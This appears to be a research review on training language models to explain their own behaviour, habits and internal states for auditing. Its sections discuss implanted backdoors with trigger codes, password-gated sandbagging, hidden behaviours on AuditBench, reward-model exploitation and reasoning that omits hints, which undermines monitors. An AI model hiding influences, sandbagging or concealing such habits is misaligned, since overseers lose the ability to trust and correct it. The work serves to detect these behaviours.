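Cheah and colleagues first tried plain supervised training, in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether the inserted word changed its decision. For random words, the correlation between its replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. Yet when these same models had to explain an answer, they often gave a generic explanation, for example that the word had no effect. A model can thus learn to detect an influence when someone asks about it and still leave it out of its explanations. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, with explanation scores of 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. (For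 inserted user opinions, the paper gives identical scores for the two kinds of training, 0.664 and 0.607, which may be a slip, so the figures for random words are safer to rely on.)

The skill hardly transferred between types of insertion. Llama scored 0.18 on user opinions after training on random words, which is weak evidence that it learned something more general than to mention an out-of-place adverb. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer from words to opinions.

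The reward also has some weaknesses. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model did not mention the insertion, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives a human reader less information. The program that detects mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it may miss a paraphrase, and it would presumably count a denial such as "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as a mention. The researchers also computed the labels only once, before training, so some may have become outdated as the model changed.

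### Training the reasoning so that a reader can predict the model

Hase and Potts made the simulator part of training. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, applies to the model's chain of thought. Developers increasingly use a second model to monitor this text for signs of trouble, but the monitor is of little use if the text omits what influenced the answer.

The model first answers a question that contains a hint, then answers it again without the hint. A simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the second answer. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds. The procedure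 is not meant to stop the model from following hints, so the model may still defer to a supposed Stanford professor as long as its reasoning makes this clear.

Because hints often have no effect, plain accuracy would reward a monitor that never reported any influence. Hase and Potts therefore used the geometric mean

G = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)),

where recall is the share of real influences that the monitor catches. On SNLI, a collection of logical entailment problems, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. If the false-positive rate is 3% throughout, that takes G from about 34% to about 92%. Over four datasets the gains in G ranged from 31 to 48 points. Asking for better reasoning achieved much less. The best prompt, which described the test to the model, gained Qwen3-235B about 11 points, compared with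 36 for training.

In one question, a woman said she had eaten the last donut after her husband told her he was saving it, and that she thought she had done nothing wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and reasoned that the offense was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally condemn the act, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The wording of such confessions probably comes from the rewriting step, which asks for an explicit statement. The model still had to learn when to make one, and the low false-positive rate suggests that it did.

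Rewriting also reached a G of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten, and it did better on hints that the model had not seen in training (81% against about 67%). Reasoning gets extra weight when it corrects a mistake that the simulator would otherwise make, which happens mostly when the hint has swayed the model. If the weight is too high, the model also learns to be swayed more often. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the rate at which hints swayed the model roughly constant in their larger models.

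The method did far worse outside the hint setting. When the edited question was a related one, with "most" changed to "least" or one substance replaced by another, simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Accuracy did not rise on MMLU. Training on hints did not help with related questions, and training on related questions did not help with hints either. Even hints that argued against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect, remained difficult. After training on such hints, Qwen3-235B improved only from 53% to 57%, while for ordinary hints it improved from 34% to 72%.

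A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They put the hint only in the edited question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it, and it guessed which hint to discuss. A model can learn to say whether a feature mattered when that feature is in the question it is answering, but a general request to be predictable gives it little idea of what to explain.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

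Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which starts from whatever a model happens to do instead of from planted hints. It runs the model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of the responses and writes a fixed yes-or-no question for detecting it. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new responses for each and comparing how often the behavior appears. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation for the behavior.

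In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the results ranged from 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

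The investigator suspected that the parameter names were the cause. Someone who sees a parameter called `max` expects it to be the upper limit, but in this function it isn't. The table gives the error rates the investigator measured and the training label each would receive under thresholds of 50 and 15 points.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Would this edit change the behavior? |
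|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% | Yes |
| Rename them to `range` and `offset` | 20% | Yes |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Discarded |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Discarded |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% | No |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | No |

Renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the error, but much of it remained when the new names still suggested limits. This is good evidence that the names misled Gemma. The "no" labels are also useful because they come from ideas the investigator found promising enough to test, so a model can't dismiss those ideas as obviously irrelevant.

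The investigator's written explanation is less reliable than the measurements. The investigator considers it refuted that Gemma noticed the bug and avoided mentioning it to stay helpful, because the error persisted when the user asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so another reader might call the idea partly right. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't treat any of the written explanations as ground truth, and they score everything against the measured outcomes.

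### Predicting an edit and explaining a cause

Each investigation yielded two kinds of training example. For counterfactual prediction, the model sees its own conversation, a description of the behavior and one proposed edit, and predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change how often the behavior occurs. For open-ended explanation, it answers "why did you do that?" with the investigator's full report, including the experiments.

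The researchers trained two models on both predictions and explanations. The data for Qwen3-8B came from investigations by Opus, so Qwen3-8B might only have absorbed a stronger model's insight. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, which removes this concern. Each model received between 36,000 and 41,000 prediction examples and between 22,000 and 34,000 explanations.

After prediction training, both models improved on new investigations from WildChat and on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that steers models through difficult scenarios. They also improved in the hint setting, which the training had not targeted. Karvonen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). On the new investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same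 conversations without special training.

Explanation training produced a clear gain for only one of the two models. In the hint setting, Qwen3.5-397B correctly credited the hint or correctly left it out in 68% of cases, up from 59% before training and slightly above Opus's 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. Karvonen and colleagues' results for one kind of hint, a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, show what went wrong.

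| Model | Task | Credits the opinion when it mattered | Credits it when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Prediction | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Prediction | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | Prediction | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | Prediction | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Explanation | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | Explanation | 0% | 0% |
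| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | Explanation | 61% | 31% |

Before explanation training, Qwen3-8B's explanations almost never cited the user's opinion as a cause of its answer. Afterwards, they did so more than 80% of the time, whether or not the opinion had affected the answer. These explanations would seem frank to a reader but wouldn't help them tell whether the opinion had mattered. The copy trained on prediction distinguished the two cases quite well, so the information needed to do so was available to learn.

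The larger model still missed 89% of the cases in which the opinion had swayed it, because it hardly ever answered "yes". Its AUROC was much better than its accuracy, so a developer would do better to use the probability it gives to "yes" than its written answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, which had to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from untrained models helped none of them. Explanations from trained models helped the weakest simulators, which benefited from a rough guide to a long conversation. The same explanations made the strongest simulators less accurate, because these already predicted well and were misled by explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong.

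This contrasts with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help others predict the models' behavior. They studied decisions about structured tables of data, which have far fewer possible causes than responses in an open conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also suspect that their tests understate what the explanation training taught, because the training conversations were long and had several possible causes, while hint questions are short and have one. They may be right, but that doesn't explain why the 8B model tended to cite opinions that had no effect on its answers.

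### An outside model does as well

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models predict their own behavior using information that only they have. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on 23,944 examples of its own behavior and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Each model's behavior was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. This matches what Binder and colleagues found when they asked models about hints, and it gives no evidence of privileged access.

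The result conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which found an advantage for self-explanation in the hint setting with the same two models. One possible reason is that CHIVE's examples are so varied that both models were still learning the target's general tendencies, and would need more data before any private information could give an advantage. Another is that such advantages depend on details of the setup.

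Reading the model's internal activity did not help either. In a separate test on Gemma, Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits with an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with any of three tools that describe what is active inside the network. One of these tools translates internal activity into sentences. When the edited feature did cause the behavior, the tool's output included an explicit statement of this only 0.6% of the time. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behavior, but not the link between them.

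The trained models did score slightly higher than Opus (0.85 for Qwen3-8B, 0.82 for Opus) on behaviors whose causes were hard to state clearly, which the researchers normally filter out. Training on thousands of examples probably teaches a model some of the target's quirks that a single conversation doesn't reveal, though an outside model could learn them too.

### What to choose

Anyone who can still run the model should rerun it with and without the suspected cause before asking it what caused its answer. The trained models' reports described above were all predictions of that experiment's result, and no model predicted it perfectly.

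When there are too many possible causes to test them all, counterfactual prediction is the better skill to train, because its labels come from measurements and it carried over to new situations. A developer could use the predictions to rank the possible causes, then test only the most promising ones with reruns. But the developer should first try a strong outside model that reads the conversation. Opus did about as well without any training, and the investigations for Qwen3-8B alone cost about $26,000.

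Counterfactual simulation training suits a developer who already knows which influences to watch for, such as users' opinions or leaked answers, and wants the model to mention them in reasoning that a monitor reads. Hase and Potts report that a small trial, which raised G from 47% to 82% on gpt-oss-20b, cost about $6. Training should start with rewriting and turn to reinforcement learning where rewriting fails. The training helped little with hints against an option, so it would be unwise to conclude that such a hint had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

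Open-ended explanations are still worth collecting for ideas, especially in CHIVE's format, which pairs each proposed cause with an experiment a user can run. A developer who trains on them should count how often the model blames a hint that had no effect. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 1% to 84% on cases where the hint mattered, so those cases alone would have made the training look successful.

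## Training a model to describe habits and preferences it has learned

Researchers can get training labels for questions about a model's general habits by implanting a habit, as Atkinson and colleagues did with their invented shoppers. They fine-tune a model on examples that show the habit but don't describe it, then ask the model to describe the habit.

### Habits that models describe without practice

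In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks, for instance by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller sum that was certain. They did not train the models to describe themselves, but when asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", the models answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In an example from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on code with security holes could state, "The code I write is insecure," though it had not been trained to describe itself either.

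Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models. They added a third from the original paper, in which the model tries to make the user say a word such as "ring" without saying it itself. The models described the habit correctly in 100% of replies for risk, 82% for insecure code and about 70% for the word game. When the researchers reduced the adapter to width 1 in a single layer, accuracy fell little except in the word game. Even a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity, gave 100% for risk, 87% for code and 61% to 66% for the word game.

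One simple explanation is that the vector pushes the model toward risk. The model would then choose the risky lottery, and would also answer "risk" when a researcher asks whether it prefers risk or safety, without having registered anything about its own choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* holds that the lottery result requires privileged access. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) more cautiously allow that training a model to take risks may also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. The experiments of Bozoukov and colleagues don't rule this out. They also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and that the vector for one habit rarely produced correct reports about the other. The model seems to learn a separate self-description with each habit, so these results show little sign of a general skill at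 self-report.

A model's description of itself can go beyond what its training examples showed. Some narrow fine-tuning, such as training on wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned this way rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself.

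Models can also learn habits that they fail to describe. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version received supervised training on recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients with substitutes. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more of the five a recipe left out. The share of dishes for which the model listed none of the five rose from 4% to about 90% with either method. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use and the model would avoid, it named on average only 0.16 of the five after supervised training and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.48 before either.

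That 0.48 can't be self-knowledge, because the untrained model used these ingredients freely. A model that has learned never to write "garlic" will also have trouble writing "I avoid garlic". The models got worse at saying what a professional chef would use, too, naming at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes before training but only 36% after supervised training and 14% after reinforcement learning. So the training probably suppressed the words in every context. Agarwal argues that the model could still access the information, because it predicted well which ingredients it would leave out of a dish. But in that test the model left out garlic only 19% of the time, so it can hardly be the same model that avoided all five in about 90% of dishes. In any case, asking these models what they avoid would tell an auditor almost nothing. Adding 20 training examples in which the model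 names all five ingredients did not help.

### Preferences made of random numbers

A model asked to choose between two words, one of them "risk-seeking", will be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett and colleagues wanted a report that would be much harder to get right by luck. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Atkinson and colleagues later borrowed this design for their example of Gregor Samsa and his washing machines.

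Each character's five random weights lay between −100 and +100. If x₁ to x₅ are an option's attributes, rescaled to a common range, and w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights, then

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

and the character takes the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −60 (both numbers are only for illustration), and the condos are equal in everything else. A small condo with high ceilings, at 0.2 for area and 0.9 for height, scores 72 − 12 = 60. A large one with low ceilings, at 0.9 and 0.3, scores 24 − 54 = −30, so Macbeth takes the small one.

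The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character. They then estimated the weights the models were using by applying logistic regression to the models' new choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had mostly worked.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues described a choice and asked the models to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the replies. The correlation between reported and used weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models answered the same questions, their reported weights had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the used weights, so background knowledge could not have produced the result.

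### Training on the reports

All of this happened without any training on self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues next gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters as examples of good reports, then tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped. They also tested the models on 100 new characters, such as a Jean Valjean choosing cereal, for whom they had implanted no weights, so the models had to report whatever weights they came up with on their own. The correlations between reported and used weights were as follows.

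| Choices | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, characters held out of report training | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| New characters, nothing implanted | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that two sets of numbers have in common. For GPT-4o's implanted weights, that share rose from 29% to 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation measured in people reporting on their own choices is about 0.80.

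The first row is better evidence that a model can learn to retrieve stored information. The weights for the held-out characters were random, and the examples of good reports contained nothing about them, so the information had to come from the earlier training on choices. The second row matters more for practical use, since developers mostly want to know about preferences that nobody implanted on purpose. But common sense could help with the second row, because a model's general idea of what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal shapes its choices and could also shape its reports. Some of the gain may come from learning to express such ideas as numbers on the researchers' scale.

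Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the intended weights as training labels, even though the models had learned slightly different ones. The differences probably reflect common sense, such as a lingering preference for larger condos, so a model rewarded for reporting the learned weights might have improved by guessing what most people like. The intended weights described the models slightly less accurately, but training on them rewarded such guessing less.

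Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, and the only task they tried was weighing attributes. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may teach a model both a way of choosing condos and a fact about how Macbeth chooses them. The model's report could then come from that fact and not from the process that makes its choices.

### A replication on open models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the first experiment on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, again without training on reports. Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and the weights they used. Only the largest learned to report their weights accurately, and only late in training. After 1,000 training steps, one 32B model chose well (0.82) but reported poorly (0.25). By step 3,000, its choices had improved to 0.92 and its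 reports to 0.83. A developer who stopped training once the model chose well would have had a model that reported its weights poorly.

The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative correlations, so taking their reports at face value would have been worse than using random numbers.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that where a preference is stored in the network affects how accurately the model can report it. As training went on, the 32B model came to depend on earlier layers for its preferences, where the parts of the network that put things into words might be able to use them. They tested this idea on the 14B model, which could not report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. If this holds for other habits, developers could make a habit easier to report by controlling where training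 stores it.

### One adapter for thousands of altered models

Plunkett and colleagues trained a model to report on changes to itself. An auditor would rather have a tool that works on models other people have altered. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built one by treating each altered model as a single training example.

They made 4,760 copies of a small open model and gave each an obsession with a different topic, hidden behind a code. One copy, when a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", answered the question "Are LLMs smart?" by comparing language models to star basketball players. Without the right code it answered normally. The researchers then trained one further adapter on 4,660 of these copies together. Call the original model M, the change that implanted habit i Δᵢ, the correct description dᵢ and the new adapter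 A. Training adjusts A to minimize

average over i of −log P(dᵢ | question), as computed by the model M + Δᵢ + A.

The training changes only A. Every copy gets the same A and the same question ("What topic were you trained on?"), so if one copy answers "basketball" and another answers "Harry Potter", the difference has to come from Δᵢ.

On the 100 remaining copies of Qwen3-4B, a grading model gave the adapter's answers an average of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. The altered model's answers without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses at its topic based on 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. Another adapter was trained on models that had each been fine-tuned on 100 stories about one invented news event. It scored 4.22 when asked for the headline.

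But each adapter barely helped on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, compared with 1.00 for asking without an adapter, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, compared with 1.21. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to name the three-digit code, and it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be a harder problem than finding a habit. Someone who reads a computer program may see that it can print "yes" but not know which password makes it do so.

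In a post about the same work, also titled *Learning to interpret weight differences in language models*, the researchers warn that the model's answers are not guaranteed to be correct and may be confabulated.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in *Introspection Adapters*, using a larger model, more varied habits and an extra training stage. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted eight kinds of habits.

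| Kind of habit | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays the risk of fire |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |
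| Harmful habits among distractors | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks alongside |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only when given a password |

Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one could. To implant a habit, the researchers usually instructed the model to behave in a certain way, kept the responses in which it did, and fine-tuned a copy on those responses with the instruction removed. They also removed clues that would have made the task too easy. In the training data for rules of thumb, for example, they had another model rewrite any response that stated the rule. Each copy's label was a short first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

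Some of these labels were false because a number of the models with rare quirks never showed them in testing. Shenoy and colleagues kept these models in the training set because a trial on a smaller model suggested that removing them made little difference. For these models, the adapter learned to describe the intended quirk rather than the model's actual behavior.

The first training stage works as in Goel and colleagues' method, but uses many different questions about unusual behavior instead of one. The second stage uses DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Shenoy and colleagues held out a tenth of the habits from the first stage, then had the adapter describe the models with those habits. A grading model compared each description with the true habit and scored it from 1 to 10. They told it to give 1 or 2 to a description of a different habit, and 3 or 4 to a remark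 that would fit any chatbot, such as "I try to be helpful". The preferred answer in each pair had to score at least 7, and the rejected one at least 2 points lower. Further pairs contrasted the true description with descriptions of unrelated habits.

Because the grader had access to the true habit, the pairs rewarded correct reports over convincing but false ones. Using habits from outside the first stage also made sense, because an adapter is more likely to make up descriptions of models it was not trained on. The second stage raised the share of correct descriptions, especially for models unlike those in the training set.

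### How well the adapters work

The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of worrying hidden behavior, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. Their makers had also trained these models not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator chatted with each one, used whatever auditing tool it had, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals.

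A lead of six points is useful but modest, and with ten guesses the investigator can be wrong many times and still succeed. Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. The adapter can therefore describe a wide range of habits, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of its many descriptions is correct.

Another test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the quirks of a reward model, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Its answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned the aim behind all the habits, getting high scores. Shenoy and colleagues also had some success detecting models they had altered by malicious fine-tuning.

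The adapter helped larger models more. On new habits of the kinds used in training, the share of correct descriptions was 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it was below 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of habit also helped, but mainly with similar habits. When the researchers trained the 14B model on seven kinds instead of one, correct descriptions of new habits of those kinds rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose habits are different, they rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, and then stopped rising. A developer worried about a particular class of habit should therefore include examples of it in the training set, and expect much less from the adapter on other classes.

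Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information the model already has. They looked at which words the 14B model's internal activity pointed to. Even without the adapter, terms related to one implanted habit appeared in the middle layers, but they faded before they could affect the output. With the adapter, they persisted to the end. A tiny adapter in a single layer also achieved about 69% of the full adapter's performance. Whether such reports count as introspection is a separate question. Shenoy and colleagues make a stronger claim about this in their conference abstract, where they use the phrase "faithful introspection", than in the full paper.

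In the examples so far, someone added the habit to the model that the adapter was built for. A developer may also want to ask about habits that model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviors from AuditBench, giving overly positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The model described these behaviors in 22% and 26% of responses when they were added after the adapter was trained, and in 8% and 10% when they were already in the model used to train the adapter.

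Without an adapter, neither model ever reported its behavior, so even 8% is an improvement. The drop occurs because, if every copy in the training set hardcodes test results and the correct description is always of something else, training doesn't teach the adapter to mention the hardcoding. This is a serious limitation, because people most want to ask a commercial chatbot about habits it has had all along, such as giving in to users.

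### Habits the adapter invents

Shenoy and colleagues also report a high rate of false positives, in which the adapter attributes to a model some habit from the adapter's own training set, especially when they apply it to the original, unaltered model. In one sample of its summarized output, the correct guess came second of five, after a claim that the model systematically downplays medical emergencies. The researchers call that claim a common hallucination of the adapter.

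The training set helps explain why, because every model in it came with a habit to describe, including the harmless models and the copies whose quirk never appeared. The adapter therefore had no examples in which the right answer was "nothing unusual". The preference stage favored true descriptions over false ones, but the preferred answer always described some habit. When an adapter like this finds nothing in a model, its training pushes it to name a habit anyway, likely one it was trained to describe.

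The mix of habits in the adapter's training also affects its reports. When the 70B adapter's training included benign roles, its rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench averaged 25.6%, compared with 40.5% without them. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on a hundred harmless models biased the adapter toward reporting harmless habits. The AuditBench models were the same in both cases, so the reports partly reflect the adapter's training rather than the model being described. An adapter trained mostly on harmful habits will score well on a benchmark where every model has a harmful habit, but the same bias may lead it to report harmful habits in models that have none.

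These invented reports are hard to spot because they are as specific as the true ones and use the same first-person style. A reader who sees "I downplay fire risks to cause harm" is unlikely to suspect that it came from a different model's label.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest better preference training, calibration or a way for the adapter to abstain. Another option may be to add yes-or-no questions to the training, including whether the model has a particular habit. When they did this in a side experiment, the adapter judged more than 90% of proposed habits correctly. An auditor would want to know how many of the errors were habits the adapter missed and how many were habits it wrongly attributed to the model.

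### What one report is worth

In an earlier auditing game, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models to sandbag, or hide their abilities, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two of these models, and 33.0% of the responses included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance. The rate was 15.8% for comparable AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

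Suppose that 5% of the models a developer checks are sandbaggers, and that the adapter reports sandbagging the first time the developer asks a model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this model is a sandbagger is

(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10.

If 50 of 1,000 models were sandbagging, asking each model one question would produce about 17 true reports of sandbagging from those 50 and about 150 false ones from the other 950. A report would therefore raise the developer's estimate that a model is sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%. A response that doesn't report sandbagging would be even weaker evidence, lowering the estimate only to about 4%.

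Asking a model the same question many times measures more precisely how often it claims to sandbag, but only tests on many other models can show whether that rate is unusual. If a model makes the claim in 33 of 100 responses, and every ordinary model makes it at a rate of exactly 15.8% with each response independent of the last, the same calculation puts the probability of sandbagging above 99%. But ordinary models surely differ, and if some of them make the claim a third of the time because of an unrelated quirk, asking them more times will keep producing the same false claim.

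Those tests are missing. The 33.0% comes from two sandbaggers, and the comparison covers a limited set of models, all with some other implanted misbehavior. Shenoy and colleagues say that they had no benign 70B models to use as controls. They also note that the adapter may have reacted to an incidental feature, such as a style of response, that the two sandbaggers share with the sandbagging models in the training set. The false-alarm rate on ordinary models could be lower or higher than 15.8%, and the 10% would change with it.

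The details of the reports are even less reliable than the accusation. A typical report was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which follows the pattern of the training set and does not match what either model did. An auditor who tested that exact claim would find nothing and might clear a model that was sandbagging. It would be better to treat the report as a reason to test for underperformance on several subjects, without assuming a password. It would also be better to run the same tests on models that the adapter did not flag.

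## Training a model to report its current internal state

A model's habits stay in its weights from one conversation to the next, but the answer to the quiz question "What concept is active in you right now?" can change with every word. Researchers can use concept injection to establish the ground truth, both for testing such reports and for training them.

### How concept injection works

As a model reads each word, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, and passes it on to the next layer. A concept such as dust corresponds roughly to a direction, which is another list of the same length. To find it, Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. To inject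 the concept, he added a multiple of the direction while the model was working on something else:

h′ = h + αv,

where h stands for the model's own activations, v for the direction and α for the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He used 50 different words as the injected thoughts. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

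He counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate and grounded, as Atkinson and colleagues also require. It must also be internal, meaning the model can't have inferred its state by reading its own output. In one trial the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then said it had found an injected thought about amphitheaters. Any reader could have drawn that conclusion from the output, so a trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the concept.

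The fourth criterion is that the model must register the thought as a thought before putting it into words. If a researcher stimulates the concept of love in the model and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because that word has become the most likely one. A yes-or-no question about unexpected thoughts is harder to answer this way, but Lindsey says he did not demonstrate this criterion directly.

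Even a successful report can include confabulation. The experiment can confirm that a concept was injected and that the concept was dust, but not that dust felt "artificially prominent". When Lindsey injected random directions at high strength, Opus 4.1 noticed something in 9 of 100 trials. The words it then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern, and he suspects the model made them up.

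Training that does not target introspection can also affect these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* scored versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B by their rate of correct detections minus their rate of false alarms. The version with only supervised fine-tuning scored −11.5 points, meaning it reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The official model, which also had DPO, scored +9.8. Further supervised training on only the preferred answers gave −13.5, and DPO with shuffled preferences gave about zero. So the contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter, though the resulting ability is weak.

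### Training a model to notice an injection

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) directly trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts. He injected each concept at a single word or word fragment, so the model had to retain the information until it wrote its report. Its accuracy on concepts it had not seen in training rose from 0.4% to 85%, within 7.5 points of its accuracy on the training concepts. False alarms fell from 6.7% to none in 60 trials, though a model with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce none in 60 trials about one time in 20. He claims that the trained model meets three of Lindsey's four criteria and leaves the fourth open.

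In *Steering Awareness*, a revised version of the same paper, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts. Some examples contained random noise as large as a concept injection, and the correct reply was that no concept had been injected. In others, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. These are some of the results on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Correctly named after training |
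|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model raised a false alarm in the main test, but Gemma did so 4% to 6% of the time in a side test of injection locations. The zero false-alarm rate therefore depends on the test setup.

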